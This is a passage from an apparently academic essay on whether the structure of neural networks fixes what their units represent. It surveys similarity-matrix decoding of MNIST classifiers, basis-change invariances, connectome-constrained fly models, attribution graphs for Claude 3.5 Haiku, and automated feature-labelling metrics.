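Lässig trained networks to classify the images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each network had 784 input units (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 50 units each, and ten output units (one per digit). Lässig trained 1,000 networks in the ordinary way and 1,000 with dropout (20 per cent of the hidden units switched off at random), and left another 1,000 untrained. The two trained groups classified digits about equally well.

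Each output unit has a vector of 50 incoming weights. Lässig compared these vectors by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Comparing a network's ten output units gives a 10 × 10 matrix of similarities.

To interpret such a matrix, Lässig averaged the matrices of five networks whose output units were in a known order. For each new network, a computer tried all 10! = 3,628,800 orderings of the shuffled units and kept the one that brought the new matrix closest to this average.

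Suppose, in a smaller example with invented numbers, that the reference units for 4 and 9 have a similarity of 0.6, those for 7 and 9 have 0.3, and those for 4 and 7 have 0.1. In a new network, units a and b have a similarity of 0.28, a and c have 0.12, and b and c have 0.58. If a is 7, b is 9 and c is 4, every similarity is within 0.02 of the reference. If we swap the labels of b and c, two of the three similarities differ from the reference by 0.18, so the search ranks the first labeling higher.

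Lässig ran this search on ten test networks of each kind. For a second method, Lässig trained a small transformer as a decoder to name one unit in a similarity matrix, using the matrices of 800 networks, and tested it on those of 200 other networks. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

| Training of the digit classifiers | Units identified by the search | Units identified by the learned decoder |
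| --- | --- | --- |
| With dropout | 100% | 75% |
| Without dropout | 38% | 25% |
| None | 12% | 10% |

The decoder's accuracy dropped substantially when it received only a unit's own similarities to the other nine, without the similarities among those nine. With only two output units, the search could do no better than chance, because their single similarity stays the same when the units are swapped. Performance relative to chance rose steadily as Lässig included more units. References from networks with one hidden-layer design also worked well on networks with a different design.

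Lässig then shuffled the input units and trained a decoder to predict how far each unit's pixel was from the centre of the image. The decoder explained 84.4 per cent of the variance in distance for networks trained without dropout, 69.5 per cent for those trained with it, and none for untrained ones. Lässig could not explain why dropout helped with output units but hurt with input units. Part of this task may be easy because the edges of MNIST images are almost always blank, so the weights from edge pixels hardly change in training, which may make them recognisable.

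### Where the names come from

The search succeeded because Lässig already knew which unit stood for which digit in the five reference networks. If the labels for 4 and 9 had been swapped in all five, the search would have matched the same units, and Lässig would have labelled every 4 unit in the test networks "9". The similarities would not have revealed the mistake. If the reference units had been called A to J, the search would have shown only that a unit in a test network corresponds to, say, unit D. The learned decoder also relied on labels, which came with its 8,000 training examples.

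Lässig considers the objection that these methods are external decoders, like a program that turns a string of bits into a picture. Lässig replies that a picture format is an arbitrary convention, whereas the search and the decoder find patterns the networks already share. Lässig is right that the networks share these patterns, because no choice of labels would have made the untrained networks' units identifiable. But the patterns are correlations between a unit's place in the structure and a digit, across networks that all learned from the same images. Someone who thinks content depends on information and training history would expect such correlations, so the result doesn't favour internal relations over that view.

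Lässig also acknowledges having measured H(I|R,C), the uncertainty that remains when we know both the representation R and the context C. The context includes the dataset, the architecture, and whether we are looking for digits or pixel positions. Lässig regards the need for context as a practical limitation, because the structure can reveal some of it. A decoder could distinguish networks trained on MNIST from networks trained on pictures of clothing with 99.8 per cent accuracy if the networks had been trained with dropout, and 84.3 per cent if they hadn't. A universal decoder, trained on many kinds of network, might infer the rest of the context. But the decoder that recognised the datasets had also been trained on networks whose datasets were known. A universal decoder would need more labelled networks, and we would still have to explain what makes their labels correct.

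We could instead build a reference matrix from the digits themselves, by measuring how much pictures of 4s look like pictures of 9s and 7s, and then match the network's similarities to it. This would need no labelled networks, and it would fit O'Brien and Opie's view that vehicles represent a domain partly by resembling it. But we would still have to choose digits as the domain, and Newman's objection applies to that choice. Attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another, raise a similar question because their nodes usually come with labels.

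Some properties can't be identified from unlabelled structure, however much of it we have. Suppose we train one network on MNIST and another on mirror images of the same digits, and also mirror the second network's starting weights. Every step of training is then the same, except that each pixel's weights in one network belong to the mirrored pixel in the other. The two networks have identical similarity matrices once we reorder their units, so we can't use the matrices to tell left from right. This didn't affect Lässig's decoder because it predicted a pixel's distance from the centre, which mirroring doesn't change.

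The networks trained without dropout also pose a problem for the view that relations fix content. They recognised digits as well as the others, but the search identified only 38 per cent of their units, and many wrong orderings fitted the reference almost as well as the right one. By Lässig's conservative bound, as much as 2.9 of the original 3.3 bits of uncertainty about a unit's digit could remain. The similarities among output weights probably leave out something that matters to content, such as what makes the hidden units active. These units could instead have much less definite contents, but the unit for 4 responds to 4s just as reliably as in the other networks.

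### Recognising a shared mechanism without naming it

Relational methods are better suited to showing that two networks work in the same way than to identifying what a unit represents. Sun and Toneva (2026) proposed a test for this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that doesn't require knowing how either network works. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. If the two networks share a mechanism, a variant should be no more similar to its own original than to the other network. The test's score is near 1 when this holds and 0 when each network is always more similar to its own variants.

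They first tried the test on small transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 versions of each. Versions of the same procedure scored high. Pairs from the sorting group scored 0.43 on average, while pairs that mixed sorting with counting scored 0.01.

They then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. Earlier studies had found that the families use different mechanisms for this task. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If a small model shares its mechanism with a large one, researchers could study the small one and apply the results to both, but they would still have to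 interpret the small model by other means.

Sun and Toneva count two sets of activations as similar if a linear transformation can convert each into the other. A stricter measure could easily miss a shared mechanism, because a linear transformation can alter the distances and angles between hidden states without changing the output.

### One function, many hidden geometries

Take a network with no ReLU and two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂. It turns an input x into the hidden state W₁x and the output W₂W₁x. Now choose any invertible matrix G, replace W₁ with GW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂G⁻¹. The output is the same for every input, because

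(W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁) = W₂(G⁻¹G)W₁ = W₂W₁.

But every hidden state h has become Gh. Suppose W₁ and W₂ are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so the network copies its input. Let G be the matrix [[1, 1], [0, 1]], written row by row, whose inverse is [[1, −1], [0, 1]].

| Input | Hidden state before | Hidden state after | Output before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
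| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

The cosine between the two hidden states rises from 0 to 1/√2, or about 0.71. Someone who compared the hidden states would conclude that the network treats the two inputs as similar, although its outputs for them are exactly as far apart as before.

The change also affects the similarities that Lässig measured. The two output units' incoming weights were (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0, and are now (1, −1) and (0, 1), with a cosine of −0.71. In a linear digit classifier whose ten output weight vectors are linearly independent, we could choose G so that the units for 4 and 9 swapped weight vectors and the hidden states changed to compensate. The unit for 4 would still respond to 4s, but a search like Lässig's would match it to the reference unit for 9.

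A ReLU layer allows fewer changes, but we can still rescale its units without changing the output, as with units A and B earlier. This rescaling can change the similarities. Suppose two output units have incoming weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. If we divide the first hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and multiply its outgoing weights by 10, the output units' weight vectors become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

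A defender of internal relations might reply that we should measure relations across the whole network, where the changes in one layer cancel those in the next. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) studies a matrix that does this. It has a row for each output class, a column for each input coordinate and one more column for the biases. Each entry is an input coordinate's total contribution to a class's score through all paths in the network, so each row adds up to that score. At almost every input, two ReLU networks have the same matrix if they compute the same function around that input. By contrast, when a network was rescaled into an equivalent one, none of the eight standard similarity measures for which Armenta reports results gave the two networks a perfect score.

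The matrix has this advantage because it leaves out the hidden units. Its rows and columns correspond to classes and pixels, whose meaning we know from outside the network. We therefore can't use it to decide what a hidden unit like the dog unit represents.

Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, also studied thousands of recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, trained on memory and decision tasks. Networks that performed equally well could have very different internal solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to look for such differences deliberately. The method trains networks one after another and penalises each for activity that a linear model could predict from earlier networks' activity. The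 later networks still solve the tasks, but with different geometry and dynamics. These cases go beyond a change of basis, because the networks' states evolve differently over time.

### When the function does constrain the geometry

Trained networks nevertheless often resemble one another, as the colour networks and Lässig's dropout networks did. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) asked what could cause this. They derived every pair of weight matrices that lets a two-layer linear network solve a given task, then worked out what those solutions have in common.

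In one task that Braun and colleagues studied, a network must report an item's position in a hierarchy of categories. Most solutions leave the geometry of the hidden states almost unconstrained, and they found one in which these states form the outline of an elephant. The similarities between the states then depend on the drawing and are unrelated to the hierarchy. But if we also require the hidden activations and output weights to be as small as possible, only one similarity matrix remains. We can still rotate or reflect the hidden states, but items that are closer in the hierarchy must have more similar states. Requiring the input and output weights to be as small as possible instead also leaves only one matrix, which depends on the statistics of the inputs as well as the hierarchy.

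Braun and colleagues then looked for advantages that might push a network towards such a solution. Accuracy on new data doesn't do so, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. Both depend on the combined map W₂W₁, which stays the same when we change the basis. Robustness to noise in the weights does constrain the geometry. If hidden activations are large, an error in the output weights has a large effect, and if the output weights are large, they amplify errors from the first layer. When the noise in each layer is suitably scaled, the expected extra error is proportional to

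(sum of squared hidden activations) + (sum of squared output weights).

In the 2 × 2 example, this is 2 + 2 = 4 for the original network and 3 + 3 = 6 after the change of basis. The minimum over all G is 4, reached only when G is a rotation or reflection, which leaves the cosine at 0. A network that copies its two inputs and is as robust as possible to noise in its weights must therefore keep the inputs' hidden states at right angles.

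Nonlinear networks showed a similar pattern. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, starting from small weights, and the similarities between its hidden activations reflected the digit classes. They then adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images, displayed together, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still put every training image in the same class as before. In a separate test, they rescaled units, duplicated them, or added idle ones without changing the function the network computed at all. When they added noise to the weights, all three kinds of altered network lost accuracy faster than the original.

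These results suggest why dropout made a difference to Lässig's networks. Lässig's explanation is that dropout discourages reliance on single hidden units, so output units for similar digits come to share features. But dropout also adds noise inside the network by switching off units at random, and this may restrict the geometry in much the same way as noise in the weights. If so, the networks trained with dropout have a more consistent structure because of how they were trained, and we shouldn't expect the same consistency from every network that recognises digits.

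In a sufficiently robust linear network, the task and the training inputs determine the similarities between hidden states. We can't infer the task from those similarities, however, because changing the output weights can make the same hidden states serve another function. Braun and colleagues found a related problem when comparing networks. They let networks drift among equivalent solutions and found that, where the hidden geometry was free to vary, the correlation between the networks' similarity matrices fluctuated unpredictably even when the networks computed the same function. The correlation between the two kinds of network with a unique matrix was stable but imperfect, because minimising activations and minimising weights lead to different matrices.

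### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption is the most extreme example Lampinen and colleagues discuss of geometry being separated from computation. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted result, and decrypting that result with the key gives the same answer as the ordinary calculation.

A toy version of the RSA cipher does this for multiplication. To encrypt a number, we cube it and keep the remainder after dividing by 33. The number 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31, because 64 is 33 + 31. Multiplying the encrypted numbers gives 8 × 31 = 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. Encrypting 8, the product of 2 and 4, also gives 17. To decrypt 17, we raise it to the seventh power and take the remainder, which is 8.

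Encryption doesn't preserve the distances between the original numbers. 2 and 4 are closer together than 4 and 8, but their encrypted values are 8, 31 and 17, and 8 and 31 are further apart than 31 and 17. Modern encryption schemes allow any calculation built from additions and multiplications, and they hide the original values far better. A probe or a similarity matrix applied to the encrypted states would probably find nothing, even though the system used the information at every step. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that a system can compute with properties that it doesn't represent in any simple format.

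Encryption doesn't remove all relational structure. In the toy cipher, the states 8 and 31 still lead to 17, just as 2 and 4 lead to 8. Someone who thinks that relations fix content could therefore appeal to how states cause other states instead of to distances. That would be a better version of the view, but it would give up the measure that both Lässig's search and Laakso and Cottrell's comparisons depend on. It would also leave open whether the states stand for numbers or for something else with the same pattern of transitions.

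Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many uses. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that limits on efficiency may partly explain why brains and trained networks have simpler and more similar representations. They also mention a less encouraging explanation, that the systems may mainly share the easy properties that account for most of the variance.

### What a wiring diagram leaves open

Neuroscientists can now map every connection in some neural circuits, but they can't record from every cell or measure all of its electrical properties. They therefore have a practical reason to ask whether such a map, called a connectome, reveals what the cells do. Seung (2024) gives a positive example in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*. Seung used the connections in the fruit fly's optic lobe to predict that six types of cell help the fly see form by encoding the local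 orientation of what it is looking at. Recordings from the cells could test this prediction.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model of the fly's motion pathways from their wiring and trained it to detect motion in film clips. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome gives the number of synapses (points of contact) between neurons, and separate molecular studies suggest which synapses excite and which inhibit. That left 734 unknown values, such as how quickly each type of neuron reacts and how strong a single synapse is. The model learned these from the motion task, without any recordings of neural activity.

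They trained 50 such models and compared the ten best with the results of 26 experimental studies. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether a cell responds more strongly to increases or decreases in light for all 32 cell types where experiments had established this. The models also predicted that the T4 and T5 cells, known motion detectors, respond to particular directions of motion.

Both the wiring and the task were necessary for this. Models with the full wiring but random values for the unknown properties still predicted preferences for light or dark well, but predicted preferences for direction of motion poorly. Models that performed the task but had only coarse information about which cell types connect predicted activity poorly. Even with both constraints, the 50 models fell into three groups according to how T4c, a type of motion detector, responded. It preferred upward motion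 in one group, as it does in the fly, downward motion in another, and no direction in the third. The correct group's average error on the task (5.297) was only slightly lower than those of the other two (5.316 and 5.357).

The two groups with a preferred direction also differed in how the cells that feed into T4c responded. In the models with upward tuning, a cell type called Mi4 responded to light and another called Mi9 to dark. The reverse was true in the models with downward tuning. A single recording of T4c would therefore be enough to rule out the wrong models and determine what Mi4 and Mi9 respond to.

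*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) develops a general theory of predicting a network's activity from its connections. The preprint, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, describes training a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" that has the same connections but different neuronal and synaptic properties. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that the connections often do not determine the activity of a network that performs a particular task, but that recordings from a small subset of its neurons can resolve the uncertainty.

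Knowing which units are connected reveals more about their responses when connections are sparse. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this in simulations with digit classifiers. Using only which units were connected, the median correlation between predicted and true responses was 0.85 when a tenth of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when four-fifths did. With noisy estimates of the connection strengths as well, it was above 0.9 at every density.

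Researchers have an artificial network's exact weights and can compute every activation, so they don't need to guess any missing properties of its units. But the fly models included information about the world that a matrix of weights alone lacks. Lappalainen and colleagues knew which cells were photoreceptors and how they were arranged across the eye, and they played the film clips to those cells, so they could tell that T4c responds to upward motion in the scene. If we shuffled all the cells and removed the connection to the eye, we could still use the wiring to identify which cells drive T4c, but not to determine which direction in the scene is upward.

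## How methods measure features and how they label them

Like the models of the fly's visual system, methods for studying language models combine measurements with outside knowledge, but a finished diagram usually shows them together. The two are easiest to tell apart in attribution graphs, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2025, because software computes the numbers and people supply the labels. Users of *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for making these graphs, first compute how strongly features affect one another and then annotate the result.

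### What an edge measures

The units in a language model's feed-forward blocks are often polysemantic, so *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the blocks' outputs from their inputs, and each feature can contribute to the output of its own block and every later one. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, has 30 million features.

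In an 18-layer test model, the version with the stand-in chose the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. To study a single prompt more exactly, the researchers add the stand-in's errors back as "error nodes" and hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the original output, and the input to each feature becomes a sum of separate contributions. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is the edge between them:

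edge(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t),

where a(s) is the source's activation on this prompt and w(s → t) is its effective weight on the target, added up over every direct route through the layers. An edge is therefore magnitude times connectivity. Like the contributions of units A and B, it doesn't change when we rescale a feature.

A feature can also affect the output through other features. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and divide each edge by the total coming into its target. If node 1 supplies half of node 3's input, and node 3 supplies 40 per cent of the output's, the path through node 3 counts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Adding up paths of every length gives the influence matrix

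B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where A contains the shares and I is the identity matrix. When the researchers deleted features from the original model, influence predicted the effect on the output significantly better than the size of the activation did, and better than direct edges alone. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the effect of deletion was 0.72.

### The Dallas graph without names

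*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98 per cent as the next word. Suppose that, in a simplified version of the graph, every internal node is identified only by a number. Node 1 is active at the token "Dallas" and node 2 at "capital". The values in the table are invented, and each later node's activation equals its total input.

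| Edge | Activation of source | Effective weight | Strength of edge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 → 3 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| 2 → 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 → 5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 → 5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 → "Austin" | 3.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 1 → "Austin" | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The score for "Austin" is 3.5 + 0.5 = 4.0. If we delete node 3, node 5 falls from 3.5 to 1.5 and the score falls to 2.0. So without labeling any internal node, we can explain that "Austin" depends on both "Dallas" and "capital", that "Dallas" has most of its effect through node 3, and that it also has a weaker direct route. The graph's first and last nodes do have labels, though, because they are words.

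Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or has memorised the completion. We can't tell from the numbers, because node 3 might just be a stronger copy of the signal from node 1. Ameisen and colleagues found a case of this when they used a simpler kind of transcoder to build a graph for a prompt about Copenhagen. One path of length seven was made up entirely of Copenhagen features. So a long chain of nodes doesn't show that a model reasons in several steps unless we also know that the nodes stand for different things.

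### Adding the names

To name the features, the researchers looked at the texts that activate each one, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. They then grouped features that play a similar part in the prompt into "supernodes". Node 3 in our version corresponds to a "Texas" group, whose features respond to contexts related to Texas, including the state's law and government. Node 2 is a "capital" group, which includes features for the English word and one that also responds to a question in Chinese about the capital of Guangdong. Nodes 4 and 5 are "say a capital" and "say Austin". With these names, we can read the main path as two steps of reasoning, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and the direct edge from node 1 as a shortcut.

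The groups depend on the prompt as well as on the features. Ameisen and colleagues put a feature that responds to landmarks in central Texas in the "say Austin" group because the token it promotes most is "Austin". For a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, they included a feature in the Michael Jordan group even though it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". For a prompt that asks for the acronym of an invented Digital Analytics Group, they combined three features for "digital" because only the first letter mattered. They also tried to group features automatically by their output directions or connections in the graph, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed.

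Someone who shares Egan's view could treat these names as glosses that suit particular explanations. One Texas feature's connection with law is irrelevant in a prompt about the state's capital, but it might be what matters in a prompt about a Texan court. Someone with a more realist view can reply that the feature has one specific content throughout, which the researchers simplify to make a readable diagram. Lindsey and colleagues describe their labels as very rough interpretations that miss considerable detail.

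### Swapping Texas for California

Researchers can still make predictions from rough labels. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured the effects of changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the model's most likely answers became Albany (34 per cent) and Sacramento (33 per cent), which are still state capitals, but of the wrong states.

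They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified a group of California features in the new graph. In the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group, and the answer changed to Sacramento. They repeated this with features from prompts about other places, multiplying the new features' activations by two or eight.

| Features that replaced Texas | City in the prompt they came from | Multiplier | Likeliest answer |
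| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Oakland | 2 | Sacramento, 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2 | Atlanta, 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8 | Victoria, 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8 | Beijing, 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8 | Constantinople, 93% |

The places that aren't American states needed the larger multiplier, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these places' features may fit less naturally into the mechanism for this prompt.

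These results are good evidence that the middle of the path carries information about which state is in question and that the model uses it, but they are weaker evidence for the exact label. The California features came from a prompt that the model already completed with "Sacramento", so a researcher with an anonymous graph could also have predicted that moving them would produce "Sacramento". The features might instead represent *place whose capital is Sacramento*. However, the Texas features also activate on texts that have nothing to do with capitals, which is evidence against such a narrow label. A further test would be to move the California features into a question about a state's largest city. If the label *California* is right, the model should answer "Los Angeles".

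### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. One reason for the failures is that the method takes attention patterns as given. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and the model later predicts "Sally" after "Aunt". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The usual explanation is that the earlier "Sally" also came after "Aunt". Similarly, when the model correctly chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed how the model produced the letter but not how it identified 1945 as the answer.

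Another reason is that some of the computation remains in error nodes, which nobody can label. For a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even when suppressing a feature explains the output.

Even when features are visible, they may be narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Each feature they would have labelled "say 'during'" covered only some of the contexts. Larger transcoders had more specialised features, so what a feature appears to represent depends partly on the transcoder size the researchers chose.

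The stand-in may also work differently from the original model. One layer after a change to the activations, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers. The swaps matter because the original model produced the answer "Sacramento", even though the researchers used the stand-in to help choose which features to change.

### Weights between features that never meet

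An attribution graph covers one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to compare features across all prompts using only the weights, and found that the strongest connections were often misleading. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the features most strongly connected to it had no clear relation to games. Because millions of features share the same channel, some pairs have large weights between them by accident but are never active together, so those weights never affect the output.

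To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each weight V from feature i to feature j by a measure of how active i is when j is active:

corrected weight = V × mean(aᵢaⱼ) / mean(aⱼ).

A connection with a weight of 3 has a corrected weight of zero if its two features are never active together. A connection with a weight of only 0.2 has a corrected weight of 1 if the correction multiplies its weight by 5. Many more of the strongest connections made sense after this correction, so this is a fairly clear case in which connectivity is hard to interpret without activations.

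However, the correction gives even a real inhibitory connection a weight of zero if one feature always prevents the other from firing, because the two are never active together. Some tiny weights rank among the highest after correction because their features are active together so often. A researcher who labels the game feature from its corrected connections is therefore relying mainly on which features occur together, and could miss what the feature suppresses.

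### A labelling mistake in arithmetic

Researchers usually cannot check a feature's label against every possible input, but arithmetic is an exception. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and charted each feature's activation for every pair. The charts revealed mistakes in labels they had based only on sample texts. For example, one feature responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, but they had labelled it as detecting sums that end in 5, because numbers ending in 5 tended to follow in the texts that activated it.

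The label was true of the texts they had seen, since such sums end in 5, but the feature does not activate for 7 + 8, which also ends in 5. To tell which of the two contents the feature represents, a researcher needs examples that fit one but not the other, and ordinary text may contain too few.

The wiring can rule out some labels too. Suppose a feature adds a contribution from the first number, a contribution from the second and a constant, and fires if the total is above zero. Whatever the contributions are, its inputs satisfy

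input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4),

because both sides contain the same contributions from 1 and 2 as first numbers and from 3 and 4 as second numbers. If the feature fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive as well. The feature then also fires for a sum of 4 or of 6. No feature at this stage can therefore detect *sum equals 5* in general, and the model needs an intermediate step, such as features for particular pairs of digits. Here connectivity excludes a content that might look right in a sample of texts, though the argument only works if we already know which inputs carry the two numbers.

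### Automatic labels and their scores

People can't label millions of features by hand, so researchers usually have a language model do it. They run the model under study on a large collection of texts and record how active each feature is at each token. For each feature, they select the texts with the strongest activations, mark the active tokens and ask a second language model what these have in common. Its answer becomes the label. Finally, they score the label by checking how well a language model can use it to predict the feature's behaviour on a set of texts.

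Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation, one of three common ways to score a label, in 2023. A language model reads the label and estimates the feature's activation at each token. The score reflects the correlation between the estimates and the real activations. If the real activations over five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the estimates are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, the correlation is about 0.97, even though the estimates miss the weaker activation.

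Simulation takes a lot of compute, so in 2024 Paulo and colleagues proposed two classification tasks. In detection, a language model picks out the texts that contain tokens on which the feature is active. In fuzzing, it is given texts with certain tokens marked and judges whether the feature is active on those tokens. A label such as "Texas" might be good enough for detection if the feature is active somewhere in most texts about Texas. Fuzzing requires a label that is more precise about position, because the model has to judge whether the feature is active on "Texas", on the word after it or on the full stop.

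All three scores depend on when a feature is active, so they can't separate properties that nearly always occur together. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reports that Bills and colleagues acknowledged that their score can't distinguish a label for what a unit does from a label for something correlated with it. For the dog unit, "dog" and "fur" would get similar scores unless the photographs included many fur coats. The scores also don't use the feature's outgoing connections, so a feature with no effect on the output could get a perfect score.

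### Labels for networks with random weights

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features from random networks score badly, as they should if good labels are a sign that a network has learned something. It compared trained Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, to three random variants. The first had the weights from before training. The second replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The third also had random weights, but kept the trained vectors for input and output tokens.

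One control used the trained model but replaced each input token's vector with fresh random noise every time the token occurred. The word "Texas" then had a different vector at each appearance, so no feature could respond to it consistently.

The researchers trained separate sparse autoencoders for each variant and for different layers, using 100 million tokens of text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, but only 32 could be active at a time. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to write and judge the labels. Their main measure was a fuzzing score, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

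In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. Detection gave similar results. On standard measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations, the random networks were also closer to the trained ones than to the control. Random networks scored relatively low in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

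This helps to explain why Bricken and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2023. They found that automatic scores distinguished trained from random networks well, but their networks had only one layer. In another study that Heap and colleagues cite, autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is different because any particular concept appears in it only rarely. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be this rare.

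Rarity matters because a sparse autoencoder looks for directions that are seldom active together. Suppose that an input vector x is a sum of such directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. If a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions change from D to WD, but z stays the same, so the sparse pattern remains. In experiments with small networks, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers with a ReLU can make activations sparser than their inputs. They leave open which effect matters more in language models. Under either explanation, an autoencoder could find a feature for "Texas" in a random network just because each occurrence of the word starts from the same vector.

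Heap and colleagues expected the features of trained networks to be more abstract, and used a simple measure to check. For each feature, they took the texts that activated it most and calculated what share p of its total activation fell on each distinct token. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

A feature that is active only on the token "Texas" has an entropy of 0 bits. A feature whose activation is spread equally over "Texas", "Austin", "Houston" and "Dallas" has an entropy of 2 bits.

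| Network | Fuzzing score in the largest model | Token entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | Well above chance | Rises in later layers |
| Random weights | Similar to trained | Usually lower, without the rise |
| Trained, with noise as input | Near chance | High throughout |

The features of trained networks become less tied to single tokens in later layers, but the average fuzzing score doesn't show this change. High entropy alone isn't enough to show that a network learned a feature, because the control's features also have high entropy. They are active on many different tokens without a pattern that a label could describe. A feature with both high entropy and a good label is a better candidate for something the network learned, although a learned feature might also respond to just one word.

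The study covers one family of models and one dataset, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. The labels for random networks may still be true. A feature that is active on "Texas" and hardly anywhere else carries information about that word. But a random network has no task at which this information could help it succeed, so the feature fails Harding's test for use. High label scores are evidence for her first criterion, that a state carries information, but provide very little evidence about the other two.

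### Labels from effects on the output

A label can also describe what a feature does to the output, which is how the feature for landmarks in central Texas ended up in the "say Austin" group. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), Gur-Arieh and colleagues automate this kind of labeling in two ways. One method multiplies the feature's direction by the model's output weights to find the tokens the feature promotes most. The other increases the feature's activation during a run and records which tokens become more likely. A language model then turns the list of tokens into a label.

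Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that output-based labels predicted a feature's effect on the output better than labels based on activating texts did. Combining both kinds of evidence worked best overall for predicting when a feature is active and what effects it has. They also used the output-based labels to find inputs that activate some features that had seemed permanently inactive.

Features in the late layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku show why a labeller needs both the texts that activate a feature and its effect on the output. Lindsey and colleagues often found features there that are active just before a particular word but make that word less likely. One of them is active when "Austin" is the probable next word and reduces its probability. A labeller who saw only the activating texts would probably call it a "say Austin" feature, which is the opposite of its effect. The effect on the output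 would show that the feature suppresses "Austin", but not that it does so only when "Austin" is already likely. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, which neither kind of evidence would suggest by itself.

Output-based labels are less useful for features in early layers, which mostly affect the output through other features. The Texas features can promote "Austin" in a prompt about the state's capital, but they presumably promote other words in a prompt about a river. Their direct effect on the output tokens might look like noise even if their effect on later features is regular.

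### Asking a model to describe activations

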